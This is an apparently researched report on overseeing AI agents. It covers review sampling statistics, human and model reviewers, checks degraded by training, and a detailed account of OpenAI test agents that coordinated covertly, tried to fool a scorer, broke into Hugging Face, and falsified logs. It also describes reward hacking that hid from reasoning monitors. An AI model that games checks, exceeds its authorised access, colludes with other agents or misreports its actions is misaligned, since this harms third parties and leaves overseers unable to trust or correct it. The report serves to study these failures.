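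The cost-cutter's note that the forty machines were "leftovers from testing" could cause the same trouble. Each later decision that relies on the note makes it look better established, though nobody has checked it. In September, someone could have found out what the machines were for by asking the engineers, but by December they would have to suspect the note was wrong before they thought to ask.

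### From one failure to sixty-two

The effect of checking less is easy to underestimate. Suppose one task in 200 fails, and a reviewer catches 80% of the failures they examine. If they examine every task, the chance of detecting a failure in any one task is 0.005 × 0.8, or 0.004, so the first detection comes after 250 tasks on average. By then, about one failure has occurred.

If the reviewer examines a random 2% of tasks, the chance of detecting a failure falls to 0.00008 per task. The first detection then comes after 12,500 tasks on average, by which time about 62 failures have occurred. For an agent that completes 100 tasks a day, the average wait grows from two and a half days to about four months, and there is a 37% chance that the reviewer still hasn't found a failure by then.

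Full review of those 12,500 tasks would have recorded about 50 failures, but the 2% sample records about one. A manager who saw only the number of reported failures might conclude that the agent had become far more reliable.

Reviewers can also choose which tasks to examine instead of sampling at random. If half of all failures occur in the 2% of tasks that delete something, and the reviewer examines exactly those tasks, they detect the first failure after about 500 tasks, much sooner than with a random sample of the same size. This requires knowing in advance where failures will occur, so it doesn't help detect kinds of failure nobody has anticipated.

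### No failures in 300 tasks

A record with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) remind surgeons that if a complication hasn't occurred in n operations, its true rate could still be as high as 3/n, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. By the same rule, an agent with no failures in 300 reviewed tasks could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%. An agent that fails at this rate has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure.

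The rule assumes that the reviewer would have caught every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thorough the detection was before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the reviewer misses 20% of failures, the limit rises to 1.25%. To show that failures were rarer than one in 200, this reviewer would need to check 750 tasks without finding a failure. If 2% of tasks are sampled, the agent would have completed 37,500 tasks by then.

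All of this applies to later tasks only if they resemble the ones reviewed. If reviewers found no failures in three hundred tasks in September, that is poor evidence of how the agent will behave after it has rewritten its own instructions, or during its first Christmas rush.

### How much can change between checks

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analysed what happens if a person can stop the agent or replace its objective at regular intervals. Without further assumptions, even the shortest run could do more harm than good, because the agent might destroy a great deal of security for a tiny gain in sales. The best result the person can guarantee is no gain, by switching the agent off immediately (Proposition 3).

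Theorem 3 assumes that the agent is efficient, meaning that it reduces an attribute left out of its objective only when this lets it increase one that is included. The person setting the objective includes the attributes that currently give the most utility for the resources they use, and values them according to true utility with the other attributes held at their current levels. Under these conditions, any increase in the objective also increases true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to the current one.

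"Close enough" matters because the value of each attribute changes as the agent moves resources. In the staff-time example, suppose the agent moves one unit an hour from each of the two services its objective leaves out. At the initial rates of gain and loss, true value would rise by 0.22 in the first hour, close to the actual rise of 0.20. By hour 30, the same rates would give a total gain of 6.5, but the actual total gain is zero.

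| Hour | Hour at double speed | Sales and delivery speed, each | Security and upkeep, each | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 17.3 |
| 15 | 7.5 | 25 | 25 | 18.6 |
| 24 | 12 | 34 | 16 | 18.2 |
| 30 | 15 | 40 | 10 | 17.3 |
| 39 | 19.5 | 49 | 1 | 11.2 |

A firm that checked once a day would find itself better off at hour 24 than at the start, and might reasonably let the agent continue. Security and upkeep would then run out at hour 40, eight hours before the next check. If the agent worked twice as fast, they would run out at hour 20, before the first check.

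Proposition 4 shows that repeated updates avoid this and guarantee improvement if the distance the agent can cover between checks, which is its speed multiplied by the interval, stays within the region where Theorem 3 holds. An agent that works twice as fast therefore needs checks twice as often. The guarantee also ends when too many attributes are equally worth improving, as at hour 15, and the firm should then stop the agent. Proposition 5 shows that the process converges on the best possible state, which is 25 units of each attribute in the example, if each objective includes only the attributes most and least worth improving and the agent holds the rest constant.

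Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the demanding assumption that the person in their model can see every attribute, including those the objective leaves out. If the firm's daily check covered only sales and delivery speed, every check would show an improvement, and checking every hour wouldn't help. They also require that the agent doesn't interfere with the updates, and a tendency to resist correction would do the most damage by violating this requirement.

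### Logs and loud failures

When feedback is removed, the failures that stay hidden tend to have the right form but the wrong content. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) tested tool outputs of this kind and found silent failures between 13.2% and 17.6% of the time in systems that didn't verify results. With a verifier there were none, though according to the paper this depends on the quality of the verifier and the task. Many other failures are easy to detect even without feedback, such as a tool that times out or returns a malformed response, and agents reported failure in 44% of the failed runs that Advani studied.

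A firm that keeps full logs can reconstruct a failure afterwards, as long as it knows that one occurred. Finding the step that caused it is harder. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gave models transcripts of failed runs and asked which step caused the failure. The highest accuracy was 52% on transcripts averaging 9 steps and 39% on transcripts averaging 29 steps, though the second figure seems to rest on only 28 transcripts. Deng and colleagues' more elaborate method, which maps how each step uses earlier ones, reached 53% on transcripts from the same collection and 80% on a set that included deliberately inserted errors.

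These results are far better than guessing, and they may understate what people could learn from a transcript. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activations of a small Qwen model. The classifier found the right step in 48% of the short transcripts, while the model's own answers were right at most 14% of the time. Still, a log preserves evidence of a failure but doesn't stop it, and the machines are gone by the time somebody reads the log.

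### Warnings without consequences

An agent may report a wrong result even after it receives a warning. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), the software around an agent checked whether the answers from the agent's tools were consistent. For example, the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't must equal the total. When a count failed this check, the agent received a plain warning, but it still reported the bad count in 64.4% of the runs with a warning.

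Having the software withhold the result when a reliable check kept failing worked much better. With a quarter of the results faulty, 3.3% of the answers were wrong, compared with 24.6% without any protection, but the system answered only 67% of the tasks.

### Feedback that does harm

Inaccurate feedback can be worse than none. Boyd's heater did worse with a faulty thermometer than without feedback, and a careless reviewer can make an agent do worse too. Suppose the reviewer from the sampling example also objects to 2% of good work. In 1,000 tasks, they flag four of the five failures and about 20 tasks that were fine. A firm that "corrects" all 24 will mostly be changing good work. Norman makes a related complaint about cockpits full of unreliable alarms.

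Correcting a model can also remove the evidence needed to detect its failures. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model. In a small experimental run, training put pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but signs of hacking in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

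Anyone reading the model's reasoning would have thought the model was improving. A developer who still wants to use the reasoning to find misconduct therefore has to keep it out of the training signal and correct the hacking another way.

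## What do human review and automated checks catch?

A firm can keep checking its cost-cutting agent by having a person approve the commands, running automated tests on the results, or having an AI model review the work. People can catch mistakes that nobody thought to test for, but their attention fades and they often accept wrong answers that look right. Fatigue doesn't affect automated checks, but a test covers only what somebody wrote into it, and a model reviewing an agent tends to make the same mistakes as the agent.

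### People who only watch

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem with human supervision in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, then leave a person to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Operators build this picture as they run a plant by hand, but someone who has to step in suddenly doesn't have it. The crew of the China Airlines 747 were in this position when their autopilot could no longer compensate.

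Bainbridge cited earlier research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can replace the person watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

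An engineer who approves an agent's commands has much the same job. If one command in 1,000 is harmful and the engineer reads 100 a day, a harmful one comes up about once every two working weeks. A more reliable agent would produce harmful commands less often. Passi and Singh (2026) argue in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, that reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people grow complacent.

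The reviewer may also know less than the system. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) compares scores on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions. Human experts get roughly 65% right, while the best score by a model rose from 39% in late 2023 to roughly 94% by 2026. An expert who overruled the 2026 model whenever the two disagreed would lower the final score to roughly 65%. But checking an answer is often easier than finding it, so these scores probably understate what an expert reviewer could contribute.

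### Accepting wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave people reasoning puzzles and an optional AI assistant, and secretly controlled whether its answers were right. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than without an assistant when its answers were right, and 15 points lower when they were wrong. People who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about four times in five. Using it also made them more confident, even when it had misled them. Paying people for correct answers and giving them feedback improved their performance but did not remove the effect.

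These were short puzzles with little at stake, and the assistant was wrong far more often than a good agent would be. An engineer who would be held responsible for a deleted database might check more carefully, but would also have to look up what the machines were for, whereas each puzzle contained everything needed to find the mistake.

People also reject good advice. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake hard cases for easy ones and so follow AI advice least when it would help them most. On this view, people who know they have this weakness should commit in advance to deferring to the AI. That could be sensible where somebody has shown that the AI is more accurate than they are. A hospital can check this for a sepsis model, but the firm can't check it for its cost-cutting agent, so it would be deferring to an agent of unknown accuracy.

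### What approval rates measure

Anthropic's coding tool asks users to approve every action unless they change the settings. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with roughly 750 sessions do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with about 5% for new users.

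This could be complacency or a better way of working. A new user who approves every step can reject a bad command before it runs, and so has little reason to interrupt. An experienced user might let the agent work and step in when it goes wrong. Anthropic's interpretation is that users steadily come to trust the tool more, though it adds that some may be changing the default to suit their preferences. People who distrust the tool may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which would raise average trust among those who remain. To choose between these explanations, you would need to know what share of harmful actions each group stopped, and neither rate measures that.

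Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* puts the approval rate for agents' requests at 93%, but that figure doesn't show how many harmful requests reviewers catch. Nor does it prove rubber-stamping, since a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of requests if 93% were fine. Suppose 10 requests in 1,000 are harmful and a reviewer rejects 70, for an approval rate of 93%. A careful reviewer could stop all ten, while one who rejected 70 at random would stop fewer than one on average.

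Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that people remain involved in the company's AI research even where AI has automated parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that, by Google DeepMind's own figures, about 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, although AI wrote most of the production code. This active involvement should help people keep their skills, but the 88% figure doesn't measure how many mistakes they caught.

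Interrupting reviewers less often can help protect their attention. The coding company Cursor uses a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, to check commands not covered by its list of permitted commands or its sandbox (an isolated environment). The classifier blocks around 4% of the actions it examines and returns an explanation to the agent, which can often find a safer way to do the job. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. People will probably read a request more carefully if it is the only one that day than if it is the fiftieth that morning. But the interruption rate doesn't measure which unsafe actions the classifier lets through, so it can't show whether the firm is safer.

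### Delegated discretion

Approval also comes late in the process. Someone who gives an agent a goal also lets it judge how to reach that goal, which Passi and Singh call delegated discretion. A driver who relies on an airbag delegates only an action.

Suppose the cost-cutting agent asks an engineer, "Delete these 40 idle machines?" The engineer can approve or refuse the deletion. But the agent had already decided that low activity meant the machines were leftovers from testing, and it presents that decision as a fact in its request. To review that decision, the engineer would need to know how the agent reached it and what else it considered.

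Passi and Singh list four things a reviewer needs: knowledge of what the system can and can't do, a view of what it is doing, control over it, and the chance to intervene in time. In the products they observed, developers mostly provided ways to intervene, and some control, but gave much less attention to knowledge and observation, which reviewers need in order to tell when to intervene.

Full records don't solve this problem if they are too long to read. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a team of five agents, had to find the westernmost and easternmost birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Checking their work would take about half an hour of reading, while a person could answer the question with a list of the birthplaces and a map.

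### The fly that stood in for the group

Passi and Singh did their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed, then averaged those figures across the group. It didn't, but its answers fell within the permitted margin of error, so it passed the automated check.

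When the researchers read through the agent's work, they found that it had used a single fly, the one with the most labelled data, to represent all the others. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Suppose three flies average 8, 10 and 12 millimetres per second, so the correct mean is 10. An agent that uses only the best-labelled fly reports the correct answer if that fly is the middle one. If the best-labelled fly in the next experiment is the one at 12, the answer is 20% too high. A check on the output can't distinguish an agent that used the right method from one that was lucky, unless it covers enough cases for the wrong method to produce a wrong answer.

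A person who knows the subject can sometimes catch a bad method quickly. In another task, the agent had to decide when each of a fly's legs was on the ground. The lead researcher first looked at a plot of the two front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so one line should rise as the other falls, and if it doesn't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. This check takes seconds and covers many possible errors without anyone having to list them in advance.

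But the plot would not reveal every error. Python numbers items from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs without an error message, and the plot still looks right. An automated test would easily catch the shift if somebody had thought to write one. Human review and automated tests are useful together partly because they miss different errors.

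The fieldwork covers one laboratory and shows how such failures get past a check, but not how often. Passi and Singh use it to argue that users shouldn't bear the burden alone. Developers should make an agent's work easier to inspect, and organisations that deploy agents should give reviewers enough time, training and authority. Otherwise reviewers become what earlier research called "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent.

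### Models that check their own work

Having an agent review its own work costs much less than hiring a reviewer, but it can make the agent's answers less accurate. Jie Huang and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) by asking models to answer questions, look for problems in their answers and answer again, with no new information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

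Self-review did help when the researchers used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. GPT-3.5's maths score then rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. This suggests the model could fix some of its wrong answers but couldn't reliably tell which ones were wrong.

Self-review can make a model that is usually right less accurate. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and its self-review fixes 30% of the wrong answers but spoils 5% of the right ones. It gains 3 correct answers and loses 4.5. To break even, it would need to fix wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it spoils right ones.

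Those models are more than three years old, and developers have since trained models to reason at length and revise as they go. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, for example, reasoning removed the effect of earlier mistakes. But a model may still fail to correct errors in its own work that it can spot elsewhere. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), Ken Tsui planted identical errors in users' messages and in models' own answers. The 14 models often corrected an error in a user's message but left the same error in what appeared to be their own answer, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, which suggests that the models had the ability to find most of these errors but hadn't used it.

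*Gemini Prompt Checklist Cut False Reversals; On-Demand Betting Lagged in Pooled Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a study by Nghi Bui in which five Gemini models wrongly reversed 12.2% of the code requirements that had already been satisfied. If such mistakes were independent, a review of ten satisfied requirements would have a 73% chance of breaking at least one. A checklist cut the error rate to 0.02%, which lowers that chance to 0.2%. A method that used 85% fewer tokens on checklists did less well in the pooled tests.

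This simple change brings a large improvement, but only for requirements that somebody had written down. The cost-cutter could work through a complete checklist of the firm's instructions and still not learn that the forty machines were for Christmas. To find that out, it would have to ask someone or look at last December's traffic.

### Models that share mistakes

A second model can review the first model's answer without being committed to it. This review helps more when the two models make different mistakes.

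Goel, Strüber and colleagues developed a measure of this for *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). Two accurate models will agree a lot simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right 64% of the time and both would pick the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree on about 65.3% of the questions. If they actually agree on 85%, their similarity is (0.85 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.57, where 0 means their mistakes are unrelated and 1 means they always agree. The published measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option, but works on the same principle.

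Goel and colleagues found that language models acting as judges favour models that resemble them, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. They also found that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had chosen randomly among the three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. The larger, more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies, so using a reviewer model from another developer may help less than hoped.

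Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes and a reviewing model misses 20 of them. A second reviewer that also misses 20% of mistakes, independently of the first, would miss only 4 of those 20. But if the second reviewer shares most of the first one's weaknesses, it might miss 15 of them, so the second review would catch only 5 more mistakes instead of 16.

Both studies mainly used questions with fixed answers, so the effect could be much larger or smaller when a model reviews an agent's commands. A reviewer with access to different information should also do better than one that reads only the agent's account. For example, if the reviewing model can query the backups directly, it matters less that it reasons like the agent.

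### When a check becomes a target

A check that monitors an agent well can stop working once someone trains the agent to pass it. Suppose an agent takes 100 shortcuts in 1,000 tasks and a check detects 90 of them. The developer then penalises every shortcut the check detects. Training reduces the detectable shortcuts to 5, but the agent learns to take more of the ones the check misses, which rise from 10 to 40. The check now detects 94% fewer shortcuts, although the total has fallen only from 100 to 45. It catches 11% of shortcuts instead of 90%, so it would also be much worse at alerting the developer to the next problem.

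The behaviour did improve in this example, which is why the practice is tempting. But it improved less than the check's results indicate, and the check has become less informative to the developer as a result of the practice.

Many developers want to keep a model's written reasoning as a check. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, describes monitoring this reasoning as a promising way to find reward hacking, since people can't read everything that agents do. Google damaged this check in the training run behind the figures that Cheng quotes. Dragan and Popa (2026) explain in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't normally penalise this text.

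The check failed less badly than the 61% drop in hacking-related words suggests. Of 100 shortcuts at the start of training, the model would have left about 11 unmentioned. If the total then rose by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking in its solutions, the model would take 126 shortcuts at the end and leave about 46 (36.4%) unmentioned. A reviewer who read the reasoning for its meaning would still find nearly two-thirds of them, but one who only counted suspicious words would report a large improvement even though the number of shortcuts had risen.

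This was one small run, and the signs of hacking only indirectly measure how many shortcuts the model took. Still, on these figures, unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, and this check can't find them.

Asking an agent to explain its actions afterwards is not a good substitute. Passi and Singh warn that these explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

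### Steering a process or choosing from its results

Constant correction can also make a system worse, even when the supervisor is trying to help. Cagan, Fard and colleagues at Massachusetts General Hospital studied an example in *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agentic Workflows for Clinical Symptom Detection* (2026). Their system used a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, to read doctors' notes and decide whether a patient had a particular symptom. Over seven rounds, the system examined its mistakes and rewrote its own instructions.

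Clinicians had already labelled 400 notes. The researchers used 200 to develop the system and the other 200 to test it. The three symptoms were shortness of breath (in 23% of notes), chest pain (12%) and the "brain fog" of long COVID (3%). The score, F1, combines the share of real cases that the system finds with the share of its alerts that are correct. It ranges from 0, for a system that finds no cases, to 1, for a perfect system.

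Without supervision, the rewriting made the system worse. Rewrites meant to reduce false alarms made it miss more real cases, and rewrites meant to recover those cases overcorrected. For brain fog, the system alternated between finding every case in the test notes and finding none. In two of the rounds where it found none, its accuracy was still between 95% and 97%, because almost none of the patients had the symptom.

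The researchers tried two remedies. A "guiding agent" watched the scores and told the system to try a different approach whenever a round brought no improvement. A "selector agent" waited until all seven rounds had finished, then chose the version with the best score on the practice notes.

| Symptom | First version | Seventh version | With guiding agent | With selector agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
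| Brain fog | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Chest pain | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Shortness of breath | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The selector did better on two symptoms and tied on the third. Cagan and colleagues conclude that choosing from past attempts may be safer than intervening while the system runs. The group's plain-language summary, Massachusetts General Hospital's *Optimization Instability in Autonomous Agents* (2026), puts it more strongly and advises against trying to steer a chaotic process.

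The selector chose the first version every time, so it discarded all the later rewriting. This shows that the firm should have stopped early, but it is little evidence of how well a selector works when later versions are better. For brain fog, the second version would have scored 0.44 on the test notes, but the selector rejected it because its practice score was lower than the first version's.

The brain fog result also depends on about six patients, since only 3% of the 200 test notes mentioned the symptom. A version that found one of the six and raised no false alarms would have scored 0.29, more than the selector's 0.25. For the other two symptoms, the guided system did better than the unsupervised one had by its seventh round, but the guided figures are the best that system achieved, so the comparison isn't quite fair.

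On brain fog, the guided system scored 0.47 on the practice notes, the highest of any approach, but zero on the test notes. The guiding agent had no more information about brain fog than the system did. It had only the practice score, so its corrections pushed the system harder towards a proxy based on a handful of patients. If the selector had been offered the guided version, it would have chosen it for its high practice score and also scored zero on the test notes. Choosing among past versions is also a form of optimisation, and it was safe here because there were only seven to choose from.

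A supervisor with bad information can do even more damage. EconoTimes (2026), in *Misleading Advice Drives 46.7% Relative Decline*, describes a Google DeepMind test of Gemini 3.1 Pro in which plausible but wrong suggestions from the user cut the agent's success rate on a set of computer tasks from 67.4% to 36.0%. Warning the agent about bad suggestions recovered only part of the loss.

If good advice would have raised the success rate to 90%, a supervisor who advised on every task would need to be right at least 58% of the time to avoid lowering the success rate overall. An engineer who knows what the forty machines are for easily meets that standard when advising whether to delete them, but may not when advising how best to compress a log file. If not, it would be better to let the agent compress the file without advice.

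The firm also can't always wait for several runs and choose the best result. The hospital's system could misread the same 400 notes seven times without affecting any patient, but once the cost-cutter deletes the Christmas reserve, the firm can't repeat the task from the same starting point.

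## What have failures in real use looked like?

In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that had set up an unauthorised message board to coordinate their cheating also broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for AI developers. The agents were taking an internal test rather than working for a customer, but they attacked a real company. This is the best-documented failure of autonomous agents so far, because OpenAI, Hugging Face and a team of outside investigators all published accounts of it. Failures at ordinary firms are much less well documented, often with little more than a news story about a deleted database.

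### Tasks with no solution

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task names one flaw in a program, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret string called a flag. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that the flag can't be retrieved this way in 30% to 40% of the target programs. Nobody intended this, but it is hard to tell in advance whether a given flaw is enough to get the flag.

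OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in parallel, some with budgets large enough to run for days. About 95% of the agents involved in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent and didn't plan to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, without internet access, but they all fetched software from the same package server, Artifactory, and could leave text there for other agents to find.

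On the evening of 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible asked for help on this server. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

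### A check that OpenAI wasn't running

The agents didn't need any of this to pass. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag without solving the task, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But some had read the ExploitGym paper, which describes a second check on whether the agent used the intended flaw, and assumed OpenAI ran that check too. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked, so they could fool it.

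This is an unusual form of over-optimisation. The score was a proxy for hacking skill, and the agents could already have had full marks. They kept working towards their own mistaken idea of the score, and the extra days of effort added nothing to their real score while the harm to another company grew. Hugging Face's security was an attribute the score left out, so nothing that happened to it affected the grade.

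However, the written instructions were clearer than "cut our computing costs", because they told each agent to use only the named flaw. Some agents also recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", then weighed this against its goal of finding a solution. A more complete instruction might therefore have helped less than you would expect.

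Training probably contributed. OpenAI reviewed a training run that had helped produce the research model and found that agents increasingly searched their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Researchers had already measured this kind of reward hacking in tests, but here training had rewarded it before the test began.

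### Working for the group

Some agents drifted away from their own tasks altogether. One noted that its task had originally been an exploit challenge and that it had since "diverged" into work for the "swarm". Others risked failing their own task to gather information for the other agents. OpenAI describes an exchange in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first one treated this as authorisation and continued.

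These cases fit the definition of goal drift, and they resemble the experiments in which messages from an agent's surroundings led it away from its goal. But many agents on the board were still trying to pass their own impossible task, and helping to defeat the scorer was a reasonable way to do that. For those agents, the attack looks more like persistent pursuit of the wrong goal than drift.

A few agents refused to take part. OpenAI quotes some that read the board, described the activity as unethical and left, and one that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset. But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on the investigation, adds that METR found no agent that tried to warn a human. Some agents also falsified parts of the records of their actions.

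### Ten weeks of warnings

The message board of 8 July was not the first. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

| Date (2026) | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left notes on the package server during training | |
| Late May | Got onto the internet | One team noticed both the notes and the internet access |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of the package server | Received an alert, investigated, and let the test continue |
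| 4–7 July | Crashed the server with heavy traffic | Fixed a flaw, rebuilt the server and resumed testing |
| 8 July | Got back online and started a new message board | |
| 10–11 July | Found exposed Hugging Face credentials and broke in | |
| 19–20 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI computing cluster | Received an alert, stopped the tests and traced the attack |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a route into the network. The people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test, and the alert led to no correction.

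When the server crashed a week later, the leaders who handled the response didn't know about the message board or what it meant. They treated the crash as a security flaw and fixed that flaw. Rebuilding the server also accidentally erased the agents' messages. Testing resumed on 7 July with the same model and impossible tasks, and the agents had a new board within about a day.

OpenAI also had a monitoring tool designed for this kind of problem, which used other models to read agents' written reasoning. It was using the tool in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these tests. It had also switched off the safeguards that stop its public models from hacking, because they would have hidden what the models could do. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted the security team "more than a day" before the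 agents breached Hugging Face.

That is believable, because the agents wrote very openly about what they were doing. But the estimate was made afterwards and applies to the monitoring OpenAI had in August, and the company that made it had been studying this attack for a month. A day's warning would also have helped only if somebody had stopped the test, and nobody did so in June after two weeks' warning. OpenAI has since changed this rule as well. For the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

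### Who noticed first

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model that sorts the company's security alerts flagged the attack. Staff then tried to analyse the attackers' log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models. The models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines.

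Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. On 17 July, while still running the test, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, an alert about unusual activity on its systems led OpenAI to the agents, and the next day the two companies realised they were tracing the same stolen credentials. By then, agents had been able to read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

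The attack had mostly died down before anybody intervened. In the early hours of 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at the same moment, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process killed them but don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on the 13th.

### Six days on site

The outside investigation is unusually detailed but has several limits, most of which the investigators state themselves. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They agreed with the company in advance on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their reasoning, their collaboration and similar points. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the company handled the warnings or how the behaviour arose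 in training. The investigators therefore didn't check the claim that monitoring would have raised an alarm a day earlier.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They had no access to the research model itself. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but acknowledge in a footnote that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators, and that this influenced some drafting and editing decisions.

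The investigators couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. This was an extreme case of a model reviewing the work of a very similar model. The Sol agents tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about, and they made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but they couldn't rule it out.

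Some findings depend more than others on Sol's judgement. To check how complete their data were, the investigators took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, so the figures of about 1,200 and 700 agents are probably about right. The agents' goals are less certain, because the findings about them rely more on summaries and on excerpts that Sol picked out.

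### METR's 44 incidents

METR had already been collecting smaller cases. Its list *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, published in May 2026 with 44 entries, covers cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to hide this). Twenty-five cases involved both. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look.

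Eighteen incidents came from METR's own tests of models' abilities. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in those tests and picked the most interesting after a quick review. Two incidents came anonymously from companies. The other 24 came from public documents, which METR searched with an AI agent. Of those, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models and three came from OpenAI. Anthropic had published more cases in enough detail for METR to include them, so the difference doesn't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often.

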